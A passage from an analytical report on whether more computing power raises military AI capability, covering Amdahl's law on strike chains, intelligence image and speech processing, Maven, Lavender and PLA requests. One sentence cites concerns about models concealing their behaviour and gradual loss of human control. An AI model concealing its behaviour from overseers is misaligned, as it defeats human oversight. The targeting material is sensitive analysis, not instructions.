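How much extra compute adds also depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. An engineer can test forty candidate wing shapes in a simulation and keep the best. An intelligence officer with forty assessments of what an enemy commander intends to do next week has no similar way to test them, and more chips would only produce more assessments without showing which is right.

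With a fixed amount of computing power, a model that does more reasoning about each report can process fewer reports. The laboratory that can summarise 450,000 reports a day would get through about 44,000 if its model wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning about each one.

### Returns from handling more problems at once

Throughput has the simplest relationship to computing power. Chips can process each document or picture separately, so twice as many chips can process twice as many. Adding more stops helping when there is nothing left to process or nobody has time to use the results.

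The military value of extra chips may level off sooner than the number of pictures they can process. A sensible agency examines the most promising pictures first, such as those of a missile base rather than empty desert. If it can process half of its pictures today, doubling its chips would let it examine twice as many, but it would probably learn much less than twice as much.

Adding chips also does little to speed up a single answer beyond a certain point. Chips that share a request must pause to exchange results in every layer of the network, and the pauses lengthen as more chips are added. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers running on H100s, a simplified formula from Erdil gives a top speed of roughly 240 tokens per second for one user, reached with about 26 chips. Using more would slow the answer down. A headquarters with thousands of H100s could serve many officers at once,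 but by this formula none of them would get an answer much faster than an officer whose unit had 26.

The choice of unit also matters. IFP, a Washington think tank that urged the US government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025, calculated that the H20 was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, although much weaker for training. Officials who counted only arithmetic capacity would therefore underestimate how much text an order of H20s could produce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

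### Amdahl's law and the rest of the chain

Computing is usually one step among several. Suppose an army is hunting a mobile missile launcher. A satellite takes 15 minutes to deliver its pictures, software takes 60 minutes to search them, an officer takes 15 minutes to check the find and approve a strike, and the order takes 10 minutes to reach a unit that can fire. The whole process takes 100 minutes, and extra compute shortens only the search.

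Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the total time that compute can shorten, in this case 0.6, and s is how many times faster that step becomes.

| Speed of the search | Search time | Whole chain | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 minutes | 100 minutes | 1.0 |
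| 2 times faster | 30 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.4 |
| 10 times faster | 6 minutes | 46 minutes | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 minutes | 40 minutes | 2.5 |

Even with unlimited compute, the army can't make the chain more than 2.5 times faster, because the other steps still take 40 minutes. Most of the benefit comes from making the computing steps ten times faster, after which even unlimited compute would save only six more minutes.

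The 60 minutes must all be computing time. If an analyst spends 45 of them studying what the software has flagged, extra compute can shorten only the other 15, and the limit drops to 1.18. Better software might take over the analyst's work, or even the officer's check, and raise the limit again. That gain would come from a more capable model and a decision to remove a human from the chain, so crediting it to faster chips would be misleading.

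Minutes saved are not always equally valuable. If the launcher drives away after 50 minutes, doubling the search speed achieves nothing, because the whole chain still takes 70 minutes. A tenfold increase cuts the chain to 46 minutes and makes the strike possible. Any further increase adds little. Military results can therefore jump suddenly even when computing performance improves smoothly, and an estimate that uses the average return would miss the jump.

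Amdahl's law concerns the time it takes to process one target. The number of targets processed per day depends on the step with the least capacity. An officer who needs 15 minutes for each approval can approve four targets an hour, however many targets the software proposes.

The same reasoning applies to whole countries. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) sketches a model in which a nation's power from AI depends on its total computing speed in zettaFLOPS. One zettaFLOPS is about a million H100s at the peak speed assumed above. But growth in the model slows and then stalls when electricity, water or skilled staff run short, and a country with plenty of accelerators may lack the electricity to run them. The model is qualitative and has no measured values, so it can't show where those limits lie, but it suggests that total compute is a poor measure of national power for a country that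 has already reached one.

### Why a fixed number of chips is a moving measure

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

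An estimate such as "this task needs 1,000 chips" can therefore be badly out of date within a year. But the 13-fold figure describes prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper or profit margins shrink, and neither helps an army that already owns its chips. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods and models.

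The threefold annual rate is the right one for a fixed set of chips. After two years at that rate, sixteen H100s could do work that would have taken 144 at the start. The 13-fold rate would wrongly put that number at about 2,700.

A military unit gets even the threefold gain only if it switches to newer models. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that list prices for existing models barely moved between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the improvement came from companies releasing better models at similar prices. A unit that spends two years approving a model for classified work and keeps it for five will get much less out of its chips than the trend suggests.

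Zhu's estimate is much lower than the others: at equal quality, the price per token fell about 40% a year. But the studies measure different things, since Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu follows the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price per completed task, but the data were too thin to test the 13-fold figure. A more serious worry for all of these studies is that test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Zhu found signs consistent with such leaks in six of the nine main benchmarks that could be checked. If cheap models do well partly because they were trained on the questions, the price of real ability has fallen more slowly than the price of a given score. This matters for military uses because tasks such as interpreting a blurred radar image will not have been among the leaked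 questions.

Whether falling costs reduce the value of extra chips depends on the task. Finding trucks in clear photographs is a fixed job, and the number of chips it needs shrinks every year until chips no longer matter. In a contest, such as jamming a radar whose software adapts, each side's improvement makes the other's task harder. An army may then need as many chips as before to avoid falling behind. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year even as the cost of achieving a fixed result fell.

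### Whether compute tracks risk more closely in military AI

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that compute may predict danger better in military AI than in AI generally. They are interested in compute as a basis for treaties because inspectors can count chips and perhaps verify what the chips are doing, but have no accepted way to examine a model and certify it as safe. If danger rises reliably with compute, states could limit the compute in military AI, much as they once limited warheads, without restricting civilian AI.

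They offer this as a hypothesis, without data, and propose research on how computing resources affect autonomous weapons, tactical decision-making and strategic planning.

Compute and military capability may not be closely related. The model on board an autonomous drone can be small, so a limit on compute might do little about one of the three capabilities Fujimoto and Benz name. The elevenfold difference between the chip-hours for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 shows that the relation can be loose in civilian AI, and military programmers can use the same methods. Any fixed limit would also become less effective as those methods improved. But a military task may be narrower and easier to define than "general ability", so its relation to compute might be clearer. Fujimoto and Benz don't make that argument, but it is probably the best one available to them.

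Their "risk" is also broader than military strength and includes accidental escalation, models that conceal their behaviour and a gradual loss of human control. A weak model that mistakes an airliner for a bomber could be more dangerous than a strong one that doesn't, so more compute might increase a force's capability while reducing some of the risks.

A direct test would give the same unit different amounts of compute, keep its sensors, staff and weapons unchanged, and record missed targets, false alarms and delays. The researchers would also have to run similar trials on civilian tasks, because the hypothesis is that the link between compute and performance is stronger in one field than in the other.

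## Sorting images, signals and text for intelligence analysis

Before the US military had software to analyze its drone video, it threw most of the video away. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, recalled in Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* (2024) that teams of seven analysts, working seven days a week, got through about 15% of what Predator drones recorded. Work launched Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project, in 2017. An agency with more footage than its analysts can review gains a lot from automatic processing. Whether it also gains from more accelerators depends on the software, because programs that sort intelligence differ enormously in how much compute they use.

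Raw material usually passes through several programs before an analyst sees it. One marks the objects in a picture, another turns speech into text, and others search the results or connect reports about the same person, ship or unit. The analyst then decides what the results mean. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the armed forces, divided the work in the same way, with software handling volume, speed and patterns and people providing context and judgement.

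### Finding objects in pictures

The usual tool for sorting images is a detector, a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "truck" or "destroyer", and a confidence score. Detectors are small compared with language models, often with fewer than a few hundred million parameters. Engineers train them on pictures in which people have drawn the boxes by hand.

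Satellite photographs are too large for a neural network to process whole, so software cuts them into tiles. According to Defense Daily's *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week*, companies supply the US government with 50,000 raw commercial images a week, and NGA analysts use about 10,000 of them. If each raw image makes 3,000 tiles and the detector needs 200 billion operations per tile, a week's images take 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One H100, running at 30% of a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second, could do that in about 28 hours. NGA needs far more than one chip because it also processes government satellite pictures and drone video and runs many models, but finding common objects in photographs does not require a large data center.

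Detectors do badly on rare objects. An army may have thousands of pictures of ordinary trucks to train on but only a dozen of a new missile launcher, all taken from similar angles in good weather, so its detector will miss many of the launchers. Enemies also hide equipment under netting or put out inflatable decoys, which detectors can mistake for the real thing with high confidence. Extra chips help somewhat, for instance by letting engineers train on artificial pictures. The main remedy is more labelled examples, which take analysts' time to produce. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the same 2024 conference as Work that the agency's analysts would have a problem with giving up 15% of their day to label data.

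### A compute budget for 1,000 video feeds

Video feeds produce many more images than satellites do. A thousand feeds at 30 frames a second generate 30,000 frames a second. If the detector again needs 200 billion operations per frame, processing them all takes 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 running at 30% of its peak does 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 20 chips are enough.

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so an analyst can ask it whether anyone is unloading crates from the truck. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and the software converts each frame into 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, one frame takes 140 trillion operations, 700 times as many as the detector uses to draw boxes.

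| Software | Frames examined per second | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on every frame | 30,000 | 20 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on every frame | 30,000 | 14,000 |
| The same model, once a second for each feed | 1,000 | about 470 |
| Detector on every frame, large model on 1 frame in 1,000 | 30,000 and 30 | 34 |

The figures for the large model cover only reading the frames, and writing answers would increase them. At the prices Allen gave for leading chips in 2025, 20 chips would cost at most $1.2 million, and 14,000 would cost $350 million to $840 million. The sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested could run the detector on 800 feeds or the large model on every frame of one feed.

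Older tasks such as detection therefore need few chips, and export controls could prevent an army from doing them only by blocking nearly all of its chip supply. General models can use almost any number of chips, but the 14,000-chip system isn't 700 times more useful, since two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

The combination in the last row is more sensible because the large model can check the detector's false alarms. A thousand feeds produce 2.6 billion frames a day. If the detector wrongly flags one frame in 100,000, it raises about 26,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at a minute each would take 54 analysts eight hours, though many would be repeats of the same object, which software can merge. The large model could check all 26,000 with about a seventh of one H100's capacity.

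With that check in place, the operator can also lower the detector's threshold to catch more half-hidden or unusual objects. If the detector then flags one frame in 1,000, the large model needs 14 chips. Those 14 chips may well add more intelligence than the next thousand. That depends on the large model recognising the detector's mistakes, and a good decoy might fool both.

### Transcribing and translating intercepts

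A speech-recognition model turns a recording into text, which a second model translates. Transcription also takes little computing power. The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech model, has about 1.5 billion parameters and divides each second of sound into 50 slices. Even if it used every parameter on every slice, transcribing a million two-minute calls would need 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take one H100 about 17 hours at 30% of its peak speed.

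Translating and summarising those calls with a 70-billion-parameter language model takes more computation. If each call requires the model to read and write about 900 tokens in total, a million calls require 900 million. Sixteen H100s running at 10% of their peak speed, a more realistic rate when the model has to write as well as read, would take nearly a day.

Whisper can also produce sentences that nobody spoke, including violent ones, as OpenAI has acknowledged. This is worse than garbling a word because the invented text reads like normal speech. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), includes an Israeli intelligence officer's account of targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The Israeli military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

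Listening to a million two-minute calls would take more than 4,000 people a full eight-hour day, so linguists can check only the calls that the software picks out. They may catch a threat that appears in the transcript but not in the call, but they won't find a real threat that the software transcribed as small talk.

### Searching and summarising documents

To make an archive searchable, a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It does the same with the analyst's question. The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

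The search step greatly reduces the compute needed. An archive of a million reports, at 2,000 tokens each, holds two billion tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter model, sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak would need about 16 hours to read all of it for one question. If the search picks out 20 reports, the same chips can read them in little more than a second. But the answer then depends on the search finding the right reports. An agency with many more chips could have the model read the whole archive for its most important questions, and might find a connection that the search missed.

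The language model can also add facts that appear in none of the reports, or merge two conflicting reports into one confident account. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, summarise a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report. It did well, but when they repeated a conversation about possible uses on another day, its suggestions changed for no apparent reason. This is weak evidence, because they assessed only a handful of outputs, did so themselves, and used a model that is now several generations old. Current models are much better at the task, but an agency would still want to test whether they give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

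### Linking reports about the same person, ship or unit

The software compares names, places, times and descriptions in different reports and estimates the probability that two reports concern the same thing. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of reports, so a million reports make 500 billion pairs. If a 70-billion-parameter model read 500 tokens for each pair, sixteen H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take more than 200 years.

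Engineers avoid this by comparing vectors first. If each report's vector has 1,000 numbers, all 500 billion comparisons take about 10¹⁵ operations, or a few seconds of arithmetic for one H100. The large model then examines only the most likely pairs, and the sixteen chips would get through ten million of them in less than two days.

Matching faces also takes little computing power. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a surveillance system that had to store at least five million faces. If the system described each face with 512 numbers, checking a new face against all five million would take about five billion operations, a fortieth of what the detector needs for one video frame.

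Wrong links between records are hard to undo. Two men may share a name, or a ship may switch off its transponder and reappear under another identity. Once the software has added one man's calls to another man's file, the file looks more convincing, and the software may link later reports to it because of the same mistake. More compute allows more comparisons, but it doesn't provide the missing fact needed to tell the two men apart.

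### What the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reports

NGA now runs Maven's image-recognition work. In March 2026, its deputy director, Brett Markham, told a House subcommittee that NGA Maven produces millions of detections and has more than 30,000 active users (Markham 2026, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham*). He said that tools that detect changes, extract features and recognise patterns do about 30% of "basic analytic work", and that military commands reported finding objects of interest in as much as 80% less time "in some cases". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA also circulates some intelligence that no analyst has worked on, labelled as having "not been touched by human hands".

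An 80% cut would be a large gain if it were typical, but Markham gave it as a maximum. The testimony did not include how long the task took before or how many objects the software missed. Whitworth's earlier figures measure other things. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports a gain of 40% more imagery sorted in a year. Defense Daily's *NGA's Latency For Imagery Improves But More Data Requires More Compute* reports a separate claim that NGA was processing imagery 80% faster than a year before, but this refers to the time the models take, not the analysts. Whitworth also described a targeting cell that went from hours to minutes, but that was in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025).

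None of these figures comes with a comparison of analysts working on the same images with and without the software, though a gain in speed is easy to believe. There is even less public evidence for a gain in accuracy, only NGA's own claim. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance among Maven's benefits but gives no numbers. NGA presumably has test results, since it has an accreditation scheme for judging the accuracy and reliability of imagery models, described in MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says*.

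There is better evidence that NGA was short of compute. In August 2024 Whitworth said the numbers of models and detections had risen sharply "with the same level of compute that you had in 2017", and the system was already slowing down. In March 2025 he was still asking for money for computing power to run the models, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (2025). Two months later the agency was keeping up with demand, which Whitworth credited to more efficient models and the purchase of enough computing power, as Smith (2025) reported in *NGA Maven Program Exploring Potential Threat Prediction Using AI*.

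In this rare case, an official named compute as the bottleneck and later described the problem as under control. Whitworth did not say how many chips were involved, but the number need not have been large, because replacing the best accelerators of 2017 one for one with H100s would have made arithmetic about eight times as fast.

The shortage could return. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, expects the volume of data that NGA takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, and the agency's budget request includes money for storage and compute. Tripling in six years is growth of about 20% a year. The agency could probably match that by steadily replacing old chips if it kept to detectors, but its needs could grow much faster if it has general models study the same pictures. More accelerators would not fix every delay. In 2024 Whitworth compared the agency's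 daily experience to a phone struggling to send a high-resolution picture, which sounds more like a network problem.

### Israel's use of commercial cloud and language models

The Israeli military's use of commercial AI rose steeply after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Mednick and colleagues found from internal company data that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

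An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text for conversations of interest, such as people giving each other directions, and check the results against Israel's own targeting systems.

The 200-fold rise is less informative than it looks, because the starting level is unknown and may have been tiny. The military's overall use of Microsoft's servers rose far less, by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. Much of the AI use was transcription and translation, which need few chips per call. Still, the military did run short of its own computing power, a problem it solved within months by renting. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, its top information technology officer, said the war had strained its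 servers and increased its reliance on outside companies.

The benefit of AI tools to the Israeli military is disputed. The military told the Associated Press that the tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it to minimise civilian casualties. It published no measurements to support this. More than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon by February 2025, according to health ministries there, and critics fear that errors in the tools contributed to civilian deaths.

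OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military, which bought OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft at first declined to comment. In May 2025 it confirmed that it had sold cloud and AI services to the defence ministry, and said reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

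In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system reportedly captured millions of calls a day. Microsoft's terms forbid storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and Microsoft (2025) announced that it had hired a law firm to investigate. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

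Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026. It said its "factual findings remain the same" (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures*) and promised stricter reviews of deals with security agencies. The Decoder notes that neither Microsoft nor the law firm had looked at the stored data itself. The inquiry therefore could not establish how useful the system had been to the military.

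Unit 8200 probably lost little computing power from the cut-off. Within days of the Guardian's report, it appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the military answered the newspaper's questions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Israeli defence units have since shifted much of their cloud computing to Amazon and Google. A country with several willing suppliers can replace one quickly. A Chinese military unit has fewer foreign suppliers, though it can rent from Chinese ones.

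### What the PLA wants to sense

China's military has similar interests in text and speech. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include some for rapid translation of Ukrainian and English, live translation of audio and video, and software that recognises the voices of important leaders in recordings. Others are for automatic weekly and monthly reports on the information gathered.

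A notable number of the PLA's requests concern the sea. Many are meant to establish what is normal so that software can detect anomalies. It asked for models of routine shipping traffic, based on the position signals that most vessels broadcast, and for predictions of tides, currents, waves and fog.

The PLA wants to map underwater background noise, salinity and temperature, all of which affect how sound travels, and to find and track objects in sonar data. Probasco and colleagues connect these projects to the PLA's worry about American submarines, which are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones. The few requests about space mostly involved collecting and combining data to project satellites' orbits or work out what they carry.

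The simplest requested projects for processing sensor data would clean up a weak signal from one sensor. Harder projects would combine data from several sensors to identify an object. The most ambitious would merge data from drone cameras, thermal imagers and military, civilian and even foreign satellites into one picture of many moving objects.

The ocean projects need so much data and computing that the PLA also issued specific requests for storage and computing resources to support them. The requests suggest that PLA units feel they need more compute for ocean sensing, though they might equally reflect the ordinary needs of a new project. Extra chips could produce more detailed forecasts of ocean temperature and currents. They would help less with finding submarines, because the PLA's sensors can record a submarine only when they are close enough to pick up its sound.

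## Choosing targets and supporting commanders

Even after locating the enemy's radars and missile launchers, a commander has to decide which to attack, in what order and with which weapons. A decision-support system is software that gathers data for these decisions and proposes targets, plans or priorities for a human to decide on. It builds on image, signal and text processing. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the US military used in its 2026 war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, but this figure alone does not show that a military with more chips could strike more.

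### From a report to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck that may carry a missile launcher, and someone mentions a launcher in the same valley during an intercepted call. The system combines the two reports into one probable object on a map, with a position, a time and a confidence score. It then proposes the truck as a target and ranks it against others, using the commander's priorities and a list of places that forces must not strike.

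The software then helps the user choose a weapon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which Allen co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of this step. A user picks a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other units by distance, fuel and time to strike. Officers and lawyers review the proposed strike. Once a human approves it, MSS can send the order directly to an artillery unit's fire-control system. New images help analysts judge whether the strike worked.

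| Step | Where the computing happens | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | Accelerators for pictures, speech and text; ordinary processors for databases | New sensor data, access to other units' files |
| Nominating and ranking | Accelerators if a language model does it; almost any computer if it is a scoring rule | The commander's priorities |
| Matching weapons | Mostly ordinary processors | Aircraft, crews, tankers, ammunition |
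| Human review | Little computing | Officers and lawyers |
| Strike | Small chips in the weapon | Flight time, weather, munitions |
| Assessment | Accelerators for comparing pictures | New pictures, analysts |

The slowest common version of this process is the deliberate planning of air strikes, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, break it down:

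- Setting objectives takes 12 hours.
- Developing and ranking targets takes 24 hours, and the list closes 36 hours before the flying day begins.
- Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft takes 30 hours, some of which overlap with the work on targets.
- Writing the detailed orders takes 6 hours, which leaves units about 12 hours with the finished orders.

They estimate that software could cut the time needed to allocate aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, and the time needed to write orders to however long people take to check them. Choosing weapons would still need experienced planners. The allocation software they have in mind resembles what FedEx and UPS use to route parcels, which doesn't normally need AI accelerators. The main obstacle they name to building such a system is access to data, not chips, because much of the data sits in spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides that individual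 units keep for themselves.

### Maven Smart System

MSS grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried MSS in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. A five-year contract in 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five of the military's top-level commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a formal programme with its own place in the budget.

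James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that about 50,000 people used MSS in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief says MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), so many of those users may never choose a target.

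Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding 179 data sources into its version by 2024. Palantir connects language models through a separate layer of software. Analysts can use the models to ask questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The most quoted measure of its value comes from exercises in which about 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison may overstate the benefit, because the 2003 cell was fighting a war, but a gap that large probably reflects a real saving in labour.

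It is less clear how much of the saving came from AI. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could do 33 times as much analysis without any AI chips. CSIS also cites an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. CSIS gives no measurement to support either number.

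### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US officials have praised the role of AI in the war but given few details. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. He did not identify the tools (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop" (*US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was more specific in September, crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

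The role of language models is known mainly from the press. News reports early in the war said that the military was using Anthropic's Claude within MSS. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a serving Air Force officer, describes Claude as an additional "reasoning layer" in the system. Pentagon officials later announced that they had replaced Anthropic's models in Maven, which confirmed that the system had used them. Officials have not said how many targets a language model proposed or ranked, or how often officers rejected its suggestions.

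CSIS says the 1,000 strikes on the first day were ten times what was possible before MSS. Cooper made a more modest comparison, calling the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The two may have counted different things, but if the United States managed about half as much in 2003 without MSS, the software can hardly explain a tenfold rise in strikes.

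The pace of strikes later in the war is also revealing. These are averages from the running totals that officials announced, which may have lagged behind events:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next four to five days, to 5 March | 1,000 | 200–250 |
| 5 to 11 March | 3,500 | about 580 |
| 11 March to day 38 | 7,500 | about 290 |

The first day's total is a better measure of how many aircraft and missiles were ready than of how fast the software ran. Washington chose when to start the war, so planners could prepare the first day's targets long in advance, and the 72-hour air cycle suggests that they prepared most of them. The military did not lose three-quarters of its computing power on the second day, so a loss of computing power cannot explain the size of that day's drop.

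A clearer gain in speed came in a defensive task. According to the Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning about a missile battery may be worthless after 20 minutes, so faster warnings could save aircraft even if the number of strikes stayed the same.

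### Replacing a language model during a war

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified US networks, and MSS depended on those models. In early 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered its models out of military systems. Anthropic is contesting the decision in court.

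Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called it a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster.

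Michael was defending his own decision. Critics Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, citing reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Neither side has published results for the same targeting work before and after the change.

The episode suggests that MSS does not depend on any one frontier model. The replacements came from companies with similar computing resources, so the episode doesn't show that the system would work as well with a much weaker model. A country without access to frontier models could be worse off than the Pentagon was, though open-weight models would narrow the difference.

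The Pentagon's experience with office AI suggests that a good model isn't enough either. GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, and blamed the portal's restrictions. Users could not build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or connect the model to their email. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference due to permissions would be larger than most differences due to chips.

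### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI to propose targets on a large scale before the United States did. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while its Lavender system recommends people. Much of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine.

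According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system about 90% accurate, and the army then approved its wide use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

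If the error rate was the same across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The investigation gave no error rate for Gospel.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law. The two accounts differ most on how analysts used the output. The military could settle this by publishing its review records, but it has not.

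Lavender's design is secret, but scoring people this way may not take many chips. If the software performed a billion operations for each of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million inhabitants, one H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do all 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations in about eight seconds. Collecting and transcribing the phone data behind the scores would take far more computing. Export controls on accelerators would have little effect on a system like this.

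### What the PLA has asked for

China's military wants decision-support systems too. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues identified were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. One was for software to detect camouflaged personnel. Another was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link reconnaissance and supporting fire with little delay.

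Other requests were for software to support strategic decisions. The PLA wants software that gathers news, social media and business data from the open web and predicts unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. At least one project would help senior commanders plan a response to major events. Counting the reports that lead up to a crisis is easy to automate, but predicting the crisis is much harder, and more compute may not help if the decisive information is known only to one leader.

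Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA wants AI not only for speed but also to compensate for officers whose decision-making it does not trust. That could make it more willing than the US military to let software make decisions. But those same officers would have to notice when the software is wrong. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on these systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. It is unknown whether the PLA adopted any of them.

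### Whether more chips mean more strikes

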